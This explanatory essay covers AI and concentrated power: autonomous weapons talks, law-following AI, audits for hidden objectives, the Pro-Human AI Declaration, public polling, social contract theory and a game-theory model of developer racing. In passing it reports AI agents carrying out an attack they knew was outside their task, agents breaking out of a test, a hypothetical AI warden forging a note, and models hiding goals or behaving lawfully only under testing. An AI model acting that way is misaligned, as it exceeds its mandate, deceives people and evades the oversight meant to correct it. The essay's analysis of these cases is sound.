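An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after a person activates it. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), many military drones do not fit this description because a remote operator still makes the decisions, and some weapons that do fit it use no AI.

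How widely armies use such weapons is uncertain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers them "already a reality". The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes an arms race that is speeding up their development and use. But activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used only in some conflicts and not on a wide scale, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The disagreement is hard to settle because, as Anews notes, public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

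Police officers have mostly controlled their robots themselves. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a remotely controlled robot carrying an explosive. The robot spared officers the danger of approaching him, but they still decided to use it and could have refused.

A coup also requires much more than striking targets. An armed drone can kill a demonstrator, but it can't arrest her, search her flat or guard her in prison. The weapons that worry the ICRC would therefore not have been enough to replace Kapp's troops, let alone a large country's police force.

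A leader would not have to replace everyone, though. If machines cut the number of willing helpers he needed from 10,000 to 500, he could choose the 500 most loyal and ignore the rest. Drones that let a few people threaten a crowd, and software that identifies who is in it, would reduce his need for helpers long before any robot could do a police officer's whole job. The limits of robots are good evidence against a fully automated coup in 2026, but much weaker evidence against a coup that needs fewer people than past ones did.

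### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols include limits on mines and a ban on blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

By 2025, 39 member states thought a draft text was ready to be the basis for negotiations, and the ICRC (2025) agreed. A group of government experts then agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The ICRC (2026) thought those elements captured much of the discussion, but that a binding treaty would need several more. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

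The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva the following month and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, about 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

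Members settled on a weaker mandate. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, but the new mandate does not promise one even by 2028.

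Armies that use autonomous weapons must still follow the existing rules of war, which require them to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm. The ICRC wants states to go further and ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people.

Even a strong protocol might do little to prevent a coup. The convention applies to armed conflict and, since a 2001 amendment, to civil wars in countries that have accepted the change, but it excludes riots and similar unrest. It might therefore not cover a president who sent armed robots against demonstrators, though human rights law would still apply. A ban on making or owning weapons that target people would help more than a ban on using them in war, because the president would then have no lawful stock to use against the public. It would also make such weapons harder for armed groups and criminals to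 obtain, a risk that concerns the UN human rights office.

### Power that people already have

Some writers think talk of future coups distracts from the power that people already exercise through machines. Their argument has the advantage of not relying on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

Hamilton sees what he calls digital domination in advertising and social media. In one of his examples, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that ads for rings will appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has already changed his behavior. Hamilton adds that the same systems shape what people think about, often without their noticing, and that users have almost no power over these systems.

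Hamilton also sees domination in politics, where executives and foreign groups can use platforms to influence an election in a country whose voters cannot hold them to account. Platform companies work across borders and change their products faster than legislatures can respond. He therefore criticises Jamie Susskind for relying mainly on national regulation, which leaves multinational companies a great deal of freedom.

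The idea is broad enough to cover the shopper, even though he can avoid the advertisements with a little effort and the advertiser's power over him is slight. The political case is more serious, because a voter who leaves a platform still lives under the government that its other users helped to elect. Hamilton's argument shows that companies have a power that voters do not control. But a power to influence people is much weaker than a power to command them, and the argument does not show how many votes the companies' influence changes.

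The evidence from public agencies is more direct, since an agency can stop someone's income. Maas argues that opaque software makes it harder to hold this power to account. A harmful decision may result from choices by the developer, the agency and the official who used the system, and if nobody can tell which choice caused the harm, each can blame the others. She attributes the problem to gaps in the law.

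Pope Leo XIV has given this view its most prominent religious statement in *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter on Catholic teaching, dated 15 May. It opens with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city. He discusses AI in a chapter called "Technology and Dominance", which begins with digital power, and AI weapons in a later chapter under the heading "The culture of power". He invokes, among other principles, subsidiarity, the Catholic teaching that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. This principle counts against concentrating power even in capable and well-meaning hands, so it is similar to Pettit's objection to the kind master. The encyclical is a moral argument, not evidence of how much power the companies have.

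A government that can already watch its citizens and cut off their payments by software has some of the tools that a future coup would use, and citizens who cannot challenge a benefits decision are poorly placed to resist anything worse. The argument for starting with today's abuses is strong, but a right of appeal protects people only while somebody will enforce the court's ruling, and an automated army would make that enforcement uncertain.

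### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose "law-following" AI that, like an honest official, would be loyal to the person or agency it works for only within the law, and would refuse orders to break it. Older proposals often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but today's systems can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language. Future systems might therefore look up the law, reason about it, and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

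Human officials have personal reasons to obey the law, because they can be jailed or sometimes sued. An AI henchman would not fear these penalties, so it would obey the law only when a violation might get its boss into trouble. The better it was at hiding violations, the less often it would obey. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a person who cares about the law only because of the consequences he might face for breaking it.

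They illustrate the gap with a prison. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his sight, and a warden who wants to punish him for disrespect forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner loses his sight. Under American law he could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same thing, he could not sue it, because the law does not count it as a person. The medical staff would not be liable, since the AI had deceived them, and the state might be immune, which would leave him with no remedy.

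A legislature could fix part of this without redesigning the AI systems, by letting the prisoner sue the state for what they do. But he would receive damages only after losing his sight, which a system that refused to forge the note would have saved. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the United States already bars many people with serious criminal convictions from the FBI and the armed forces. They would similarly bar AI systems from certain government jobs unless the systems demonstrably follow the law.

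A simpler answer is to keep AI agents out of government, or to limit them severely. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of this but do not rule it out, because AI could improve public services and a narrower safeguard would preserve that benefit. Their argument seems right for most government work. It is less convincing for the few jobs a coup would depend on, such as commanding troops, where human slowness and independence help protect against one.

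An AI system can also know the law and still break it. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote that the attack fell outside their task but carried on. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments verify that a system will obey the law, even when someone instructs it not to, before giving it any power. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal and technical sides of this proposal. The legal side is easier because several legal systems already recognise bodies that have duties without being full legal persons. The technical side is harder because a system might behave lawfully only while people are testing it.

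The idea of law-following AI is still at an early stage. Even scholars brought together to develop it call the technology only "plausibly desirable" (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

### Finding a hidden loyalty

An AI system that is secretly loyal to a person or small group could obey the law for years and then start breaking it. Testing its ordinary behavior would not reveal that loyalty, so auditors would have to look for it directly.

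In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the researchers who hid it were not trying to seize power. The result suggests that outside auditors offer weak protection if they can only talk to the finished model, and that they need access to the training records. They would also need to repeat the audit after every update, and the head of the company must not be able to dismiss them.

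Sharing access to AI addresses a different danger. If the legislature, the courts and independent inspectors had AI systems as capable as the president's, they could examine his plans and check whether his orders were legal as fast as his staff produced them. But wider access also lets more people misuse AI, for instance for hacking, so the most dangerous abilities would need tighter limits than the rest.

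Giving everyone access to AI does not give everyone a share of physical force. A court with an excellent AI system could declare a coup illegal within minutes, but it could not enforce that ruling if every soldier were a robot that answered to the president. The courts would need some part in the robots' chain of command, such as a requirement that a judge approve any use of them against the public. Keeping enough human soldiers and police to carry out a court's orders would be a cruder protection, but it would not depend on a correct audit of the robots' software.

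### Servants who can say no

A machine that always obeys is safe only if the people giving it orders can be trusted. A machine that may refuse orders can act as a check on those people, but this gives it some power of its own, and someone has to decide when it should refuse. People who fear an AI takeover tend to want machines to be more obedient, while people who fear a coup tend to want them to be less obedient.

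How much power a robot gains from being able to refuse orders depends on whether it only declines or also acts against the person who gave the order. A police robot that declines to arrest a journalist leaves things as they are. If it also arrested the minister who gave the order, it would be choosing who governs. The modest form of law-following AI only declines. Declining still gives it some power, as Kapp's opponents found when the generals stood aside, but people can correct a refusal more easily than an arrest or a killing, provided they have another way to get the job done.

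Suppose a president narrowly loses an election, claims fraud and orders an automated police force to seize the ballot boxes. A force that obeys every order would seize them within the hour, but one that follows the law would look for a warrant, find none and refuse. The president would then go to court, and if the judges ruled against him, the boxes would stay where they are.

Now suppose he has spent four years appointing loyal judges, and they grant the warrant. The law-following force seizes the boxes too, because the order is now lawful on its face. A human officer might still refuse out of conscience. Designers could try to give machines a conscience, but every machine officer in the country would then follow the designers' idea of conscience, and voters would have had little say in it. A company that could teach the police when to defy a court would have much of the power that the safeguard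 was meant to deny the president.

The refusal could also be wrong. If a flood is coming and the system misreads the law on forced evacuation, people may drown before the legal question is settled. Human police could step in, if there were still enough of them. A government that had kept enough human police could accept machines that sometimes refuse, since a mistaken refusal would delay its response without preventing it. It would also be harder to overthrow, because anyone who captured the machines would still have to persuade the human police.

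## What would people have to agree on, and who decides?

A police robot that can refuse orders needs rules about when to refuse, and somebody has to write them. Governments have always faced a similar problem, because their laws bind people who never chose them. In social contract theory, a tradition in political philosophy, a government's authority comes from an agreement among the people it governs. The best-known social contract theorists disagreed about the terms of that agreement, and their answers lead to very different agreements about machines.

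### Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after years of civil war in England. He thought that people without a government would live in constant fear of one another, so they would do better to submit to a single power strong enough to keep the peace. In his scheme, the ruler promises nothing in return and his subjects cannot dismiss him, though anyone may still resist being killed. The same reasoning could justify handing power to an AI that kept the peace better than any king or, if the main danger is a race between AI developers, setting up a powerful authority over all of them. Either arrangement would keep people safe from one another but leave them unable to remove the machine or authority that ruled them.

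John Locke found that bargain absurd. He wrote in 1689 that people who took care to avoid polecats and foxes would hardly think it safe to be devoured by lions. He argued that rulers hold power on trust and that the people may take it back if rulers break that trust. On this view, people could delegate a great deal to machines as long as they could still run things without them. Locke also held that nobody can give away more power than he has over himself, which is why he thought no one could agree to become a slave. By that argument, a vote to install a machine ruler that nobody could ever remove would be void, even if it were unanimous.

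In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that people are free under a law only if they help to make it, and he mocked the English for being free only while they were electing a parliament. By that standard, if a company wrote the rules for an AI system that ran a country's courts and the public had no part in writing them, the public would be living under the company's laws, even if the rules were wise and the public could shut the system down.

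All three have to explain how people who never signed anything could have agreed. Locke argued that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads gives tacit consent to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

Many later philosophers ask what people would accept instead of what they did accept. In 1971, John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. In 1998, T. M. Scanlon looked for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. These tests can take account of people who cannot sign an agreement, including those not yet born. A rule that let a robot's maker keep a secret link to every household would fail both tests, since anyone might turn out to be the customer. But Ronald Dworkin objected that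 a hypothetical contract is not a contract. A landlord can't collect rent on the grounds that a reasonable tenant would have signed the lease. So the tests help show whether terms are fair, but not who has the right to impose them.

### The terms on offer

In March 2026 a coalition of trade unions, religious groups, AI safety organisations and others put forward *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It has 33 clauses in five parts and is the most detailed set of terms to attract wide support. Its individual endorsers include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, as well as Bengio and Russell.

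The first part, on keeping humans in charge, bears most directly on domination. People would choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, and would have the authority and capacity to understand, guide and override it. Operators of powerful systems would need a way to shut them down promptly. Developers would be barred from designing systems that copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before anyone developed them, unless people could clearly control them. Nobody could develop superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

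The second part, on concentrated power, opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts, calls for broad sharing of AI's benefits, and requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society. It also rules out AI development that would irreversibly limit humanity's control over its future. The third part protects family life and children, and would have companies test chatbots before release, much as drug makers test medicines. The fourth covers liberty and privacy and rejects legal personhood for AI systems. The last makes companies liable for harm, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases, and bars companies from undue influence over their regulators.

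The first part, which allows delegation only if people can reverse it, resembles Locke's view. The clause on democratic support is closer to Rousseau's.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks for much less. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work *will* be done safely and controllably. The Declaration repeats the demand but requires scientists to agree only that the work *can* be done that way. One careful laboratory might be enough to show that superintelligence can be safe, but to show that it will be safe, scientists would also have to predict how every company allowed to build it would behave.

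When Pope Leo XIV (2026) presented his encyclical on 25 May, he said that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from ways of thinking that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He compared it to nuclear energy, which must also serve everyone, and added that people must build as well as disarm. An instrument needs someone to use it, so his words apply most naturally to people who rule others through machines. The Statement is mainly about machines that outperform people, and the Declaration covers both dangers.

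All three accept that AI can do a great deal of good, and none calls for an end to AI in general. Neither the Statement nor the Declaration names a body that would enforce the ban.

### Words that need a definition

Diplomats have long debated "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons without settling what it requires. The Declaration does better than most texts by pairing authority with capacity. Suppose an engineer must approve every change that an AI system makes to a power grid, and the system proposes 600 an hour. She has the authority to refuse any of them, but with six seconds for each, she lacks the capacity to understand them. Without a test of capacity, a company could comply by hiring someone to approve every change without understanding it. A regulator could create such a test by setting a minimum time for each decision, or by inserting deliberately bad proposals and counting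 how many the engineer catches.

"Strong public buy-in" is harder to define. The phrase doesn't specify whether the public is one country's or the world's, whether 51% support is strong, whether a poll is enough without a vote, or whether the public could change its mind once development had begun. "Broad scientific consensus" is similarly vague. LeCun and Bengio disagree sharply about the danger, so the result would depend heavily on who chose the scientists.

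The off-switch clause looks more precise, and an inspector could check it by switching a system off. But the switch could go in more than one place, and a switch in one data centre does not stop a copy running in another. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes three layers of control: over the specialised chips that AI systems need, over the running model (for instance by cutting off customers' access), and over data centres' electricity and network connections.

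The ban on systems that resist shutdown has a less obvious gap, because it applies only to systems designed to do so. Nobody at OpenAI designed the agents in the July incident to break out of their test, so a company in the same position could argue that it had complied. A better clause would prohibit running any system that resists shutdown in testing, whatever its developers intended.

The Declaration needed some vagueness to win broad support. Bannon and Rice probably could not agree on a definition of monopoly, but both could endorse a clause against monopolies. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, commented when signing that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy. The Declaration is therefore better read as a list of subjects for negotiation than as a draft law.

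### What Americans told pollsters

Several polls by organisations with no stake in the Declaration found wide unease about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

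Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) had similar results earlier in the year. Campaigners also commissioned polls. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) tested the Declaration's principles, and the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that works on AI regulation, ran a survey in June.

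| Poll (2026) | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults, 17–23 February | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adult citizens, 17 February–20 March | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters, 19–20 February | Human control and accountability, or fast development with few rules? | Human control 80%, fast development 10% |
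| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |

The campaigners' polls show larger majorities, and their wording probably explains part of the difference. The Future of Life Institute grouped human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights and legal liability in one option, so someone who cared only about children would have had to choose human control too. The other option promised fast progress and let markets decide what works, but didn't mention any disease that AI might cure.

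The AI Policy Institute's survey is more revealing because it asked voters to compare the same ban with different alternatives. The ban would have stopped anyone from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred a middle option, mandatory standards, to the ban by 66% to 21%.

This is a reason for caution about the Future of Life Institute's finding that 69% of voters agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, with 9% against. Respondents rated that statement by itself, and many might still prefer strict standards if given the choice. The two results are compatible, though, since a person can want to keep improving today's systems under strict rules and still oppose building superintelligence.

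The choice of sample matters too. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC survey of 24 to 28 September, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. Pew also found young adults more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. The AI Policy Institute found nearly the reverse, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. The institute asked a different question and recruited from online panels that people choose to join, while Pew recruits its panel at random. The results differ too much to rely on a single poll for what young people want.

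Few of these questions required people to give anything up. Gallup included one that did in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on America's technological competition with other countries. In that survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. This is stronger evidence than answers to a question about whether human control is important, because people can say yes to that without giving anything up. But Gallup did not specify which rules it meant or how long a delay people would tolerate.

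### Whether answers and signatures are consent

Consent ordinarily requires that people know what they are agreeing to, that they can refuse, and that both sides treat the answer as binding. A poll does badly on all three. Respondents spend perhaps a few seconds on each question and never see the full terms, and no company or government has promised to abide by the result.

A signature is more deliberate, because the signer chose to endorse a particular text. By late July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by Ekō, a campaign group. That is about one person in 115,000 worldwide. The total shows that many people care strongly, but it can't show how many would refuse to sign, because the page doesn't let people register opposition.

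Companies have no better claim to public consent. They could argue, as Locke might have, that people accept AI by using it. But Pew found that about half of American adults use chatbots and 63% of adults think AI is advancing too quickly, so many users must hold that view. Six in ten adults also read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Most of them presumably never asked for the summaries, so they are much like Hume's sleeping passenger.

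The polls therefore suggest that Americans have not agreed to the current pace of development. They are weaker evidence that Americans have agreed to the Declaration's terms, and they provide no evidence about the other 95% or so of humanity, whom a superintelligence would also affect.

### People who would not sign

Opponents of limits on AI argue, according to the AI Policy Institute, that rules introduced too early would sacrifice the technology's benefits and let China get ahead. They say AI already speeds up the search for new drugs, gives more people access to legal and medical expertise, and lets small businesses do what only large companies could do before. Trump has opposed a slowdown because he doesn't want China to get ahead. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he compared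 to murder.

This argument is serious, and the public partly shares its premise. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research. If a treaty lasting until 2040 blocked a cure that AI would have found by 2033, a patient could die of that disease in 2035. But the argument is stronger against some terms than others. Labelling chatbots and making companies pay for harm would delay few cures, if any. A ban on superintelligence might delay many, depending on whether narrower systems could find the same cures, which nobody knows yet. The worry about China depends on whether rivals would accept the same limits.

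Another group suspects that the rules would benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. In 2023, LeCun accused the heads of several leading AI companies of using fear to gain control of the industry through regulation. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, made a similar charge. Suppose a new law required safety tests that cost $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to spend twice its revenue. The start-up would close or sell itself to the larger company, leaving fewer companies with power over AI.

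That would be a bad result for an agreement against domination, since it would make it easier for a few people to seize power. A legislature could avoid much of this by applying the costly duties only to the most capable systems, which small companies rarely build. The Declaration partly does this by reserving its strictest review for highly autonomous systems. A ban on superintelligence would also restrict the largest companies most, because they are the ones trying to build it. The danger would return if a government later lifted the ban for one or two approved companies.

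Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, rejects the aim itself. He expects machines to succeed humanity and thinks people should prepare for this and even welcome it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
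2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI systems or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably take over. He thinks people can choose whether to see them as strangers or as their own offspring. Parents who try to control their children's whole lives usually do harm, and he doubts that people have any more right to dictate the distant future.

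Sutton's first step is the most damaging to the hope of an agreement, because the disagreement he describes is real. But people have agreed on limited matters without agreeing on how to run the world. Most countries have joined treaties against chemical and biological weapons, though some members have broken them. In his fourth step, Sutton too quickly assumes that intelligence leads to power, even though the most intelligent people in a country seldom rule it. Sparrow makes the same assumption from the opposite side of the debate.

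Even if succession were inevitable, it would matter a good deal whether it came in 20 years or 2,000, and whether the people alive at the time had agreed to it. Sutton may welcome machine successors for himself but, as in Locke's point about slavery, he cannot accept them for anyone else. The Declaration dismisses people who would replace humanity as an "influential fringe". A fair process would still have to hear them, because an agreement that counts only people who already share its aim is not a social agreement.

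### Who may decide for everyone

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum compare having experts in ethics work out the rules an AI system must follow with letting the people affected decide. If anyone could prove which moral rules were correct, this choice would matter less, because the proof would justify the rules to everybody. Nobody can, so those who impose rules need some other justification, and supporters of democracy hope a fair procedure will provide it.

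One argument for letting the public decide is that large groups make fewer mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century, supports this under certain conditions. If a question has a right answer and each voter has a 55% chance of finding it, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. But voters must judge independently, and each must be more likely to be right than wrong. If each had only a 45% chance, the majority of 1,001 would be wrong about 99.9% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum add that the same theorem could be used to support a panel of experts, and that it assumes a correct answer exists, which people doubt about moral questions.

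They find more promise in the argument that democracy prevents unjustified coercion. To make it work, its supporters have to show that

1. an AI system's rules can coerce the people who use it,
2. such coercion would be unjustified,
3. a democratic procedure could justify it, and
4. experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

The last claim is the hardest to establish. Experts' rules would not coerce people who could easily switch to a system with different values. Experts could also account for moral uncertainty by following a rule that weights each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose an expert is 70% confident that eating meat is harmless and 30% confident that it is gravely wrong. If it is harmless, she scores a shopping assistant's refusal to buy meat at −1, for the annoyance, and buying it at 0. If it is wrong, she scores refusing at 0 and buying at −10. Refusing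 then has an expected score of −0.7 and buying has −3, so under this rule the assistant should refuse, even though she thinks eating meat is probably harmless.

A customer could fairly ask who chose those numbers. The answer matters most for systems she can't switch away from, such as those used by the police or a welfare agency, so the case for democratic control is strongest there.

Democracy also has what Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem, because every procedure relies on rules that somebody had to choose first, such as who may vote and whether all votes count equally. No solution is perfect, but people can start with institutions that most of them already accept and keep the power to revise the result. The terms that everyone can accept may also be too general to restrain a machine, and if officials fill in the details, the public again lives by rules it did not choose.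 For at least some uses, Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public input, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

The Statement's two conditions are a mixture of this kind. Scientists would judge whether superintelligence was safe, and the public would judge whether it was wanted. Safety is not only a scientific question, however. Scientists might estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, but the people who would bear that risk have a better claim to decide whether it is safe enough.

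Companies decide most of these matters now, but Anthropic has tried asking the public. It trains its Claude models partly on a list of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a sample of about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements through Polis, an online tool, and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support across groups that otherwise disagreed, and rewrote them as principles.

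About half the ideas on the public's list were also on Anthropic's list. The public put more emphasis on impartial answers and access for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each list. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social categories. In 2024 Anthropic added a disability rights principle from this research to Claude 3's constitution.

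The exercise is good evidence that ordinary people can write workable rules for an AI system without making it less useful, but it gave them very little power. Anthropic chose the question, helped edit the answers and decided which principle to adopt, and the participants had no way to object. Maas's warning about inviting the public to help with design applies here, since nothing obliged the company to listen. The exercise also covered only how a chatbot should answer, a much smaller matter than whether to build a superintelligence.

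A citizens' assembly can have more influence when an elected government agrees to act on its work. In 2016 Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, selected to reflect the population and chaired by a judge. Its members heard evidence and arguments about abortion over several weekends and recommended changing the constitution. Parliament drafted an amendment, and 66% of voters approved it in 2018. The members had time to learn about a hard subject, which people answering a poll do not, and voters could still reject their advice.

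Something similar could give "strong public buy-in" a definite meaning. A legislature could forbid developing superintelligence unless a panel of scientists judged the risk acceptably low, an assembly examined that judgement, and voters approved development in a referendum. Elected governments would have to run the process because only they can make its result binding. Yet Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% lacked confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI better, as Pointer reports. Voters can at least remove a government, but not a company's board.

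Voters in a national referendum can't consent for the rest of the world. This is a bigger problem when they approve building superintelligence than when they ban it. Banning their own companies from building it doesn't put foreigners under a new power, and they can lift the ban later, but building it may create a power over everyone that nobody can remove. So it makes sense to require much broader consent for building it than for banning it. Andreessen's objection still has some force, because lifting a ban later wouldn't help people who had already died waiting for a cure.

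## Why would rival companies and governments keep such an agreement?

Companies could break an agreement even if voters had approved every term. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, yet he runs a company that builds it. He has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen even without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Even a developer that is neither greedy nor dishonest may reason this way. If it expects its rivals to race, it may think that holding back would leave it behind without making anyone safer.

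### A game with two developers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, offers a simple version of the problem. Suppose two developers each choose either to pace, building no faster than safety work allows, or to race. The numbers below are one developer's pay-offs, in units of whatever it cares about.

| This developer's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
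| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with no penalty | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with an expected fine of 2 for a lone racer | 2 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each scores one point more by racing than by pacing, whatever the other does. So both race and score 1 each, though they would score 3 each if both paced. Promises don't help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise to pace still scores more by racing.

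If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability *d* and fine it *F*, its average payoff falls to 4 − *dF*. A fine of 4 with an even chance of detection makes *dF* equal to 2, and so does a fine of 10 with a one-in-five chance. The lone racer then expects 2, which is less than it would get by pacing. But racing is still the better choice against a rival that races. The result is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

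If the rival paces with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* from pacing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 from racing, so pacing is better when *p* is above one half. For other penalties, the threshold is 1/(*dF*), where *dF* is the expected fine. An expected fine of 4 lowers the threshold to one quarter. If the expected fine is 1 or less, pacing is never the better choice.

Promises may be of little use even in an assurance game, where each side is looking for a reason to trust the other, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. A developer that means to race gets 2 if its rival paces and 1 if its rival races, so it too wants the rival to pace and will promise whatever makes that more likely. Each side therefore learns much more from evidence of what the other is doing than from its promises.

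### What the game leaves out

Several companies build advanced AI, and trust is harder to sustain in a larger group. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of keeping to the agreed pace, the chance that all five do is only 59%. With ten rivals, it falls to 35%.

The developers are also unequal. One with a two-year lead can slow down and stay ahead, but a pause that keeps everyone in the same position offers little to the company in fourth place. Secret progress also makes an agreement harder to keep, because it lowers the chance of detection and leaves everyone unsure of *p*. A rival that has released nothing for six months may have paused or may be hiding its best work.

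Rivals also face the same choice many times, which can help them keep the agreement. A developer that races today gets 4 once, but if its rival then races for good, it gets 1 in every later round. Steady pacing gives a higher total as long as each round has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to another. The threat of a rival racing later does not deter a developer that expects to win outright, because a win would leave no later rounds.

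The largest omission is the harm to everyone if racing ends in loss of control. Suppose any racing brings a 10% chance of a disaster that would take 20 points from each developer. The expected loss is 2 points each unless both pace, so a lone racer gets 2, a lone pacer −2 and two racers −1 each. This is an assurance game with the same threshold of one half, even without a fine.

Fear of catastrophe can therefore deter developers from racing, as a fine would, but only if they feel it. With these numbers, a developer that puts the risk below 5% is still in a prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. If racing accounts for most of that risk, he should want to pace as long as he trusts his rivals to do the same. LeCun, who finds the danger ridiculous, would not have this reason to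 pace.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The game predicts this choice for a company that expects others to race, since a company that slows down alone gets the worst outcome. The decision also shows why leads matter, because Anthropic left open the possibility of a pause when it would lose the least by slowing down.

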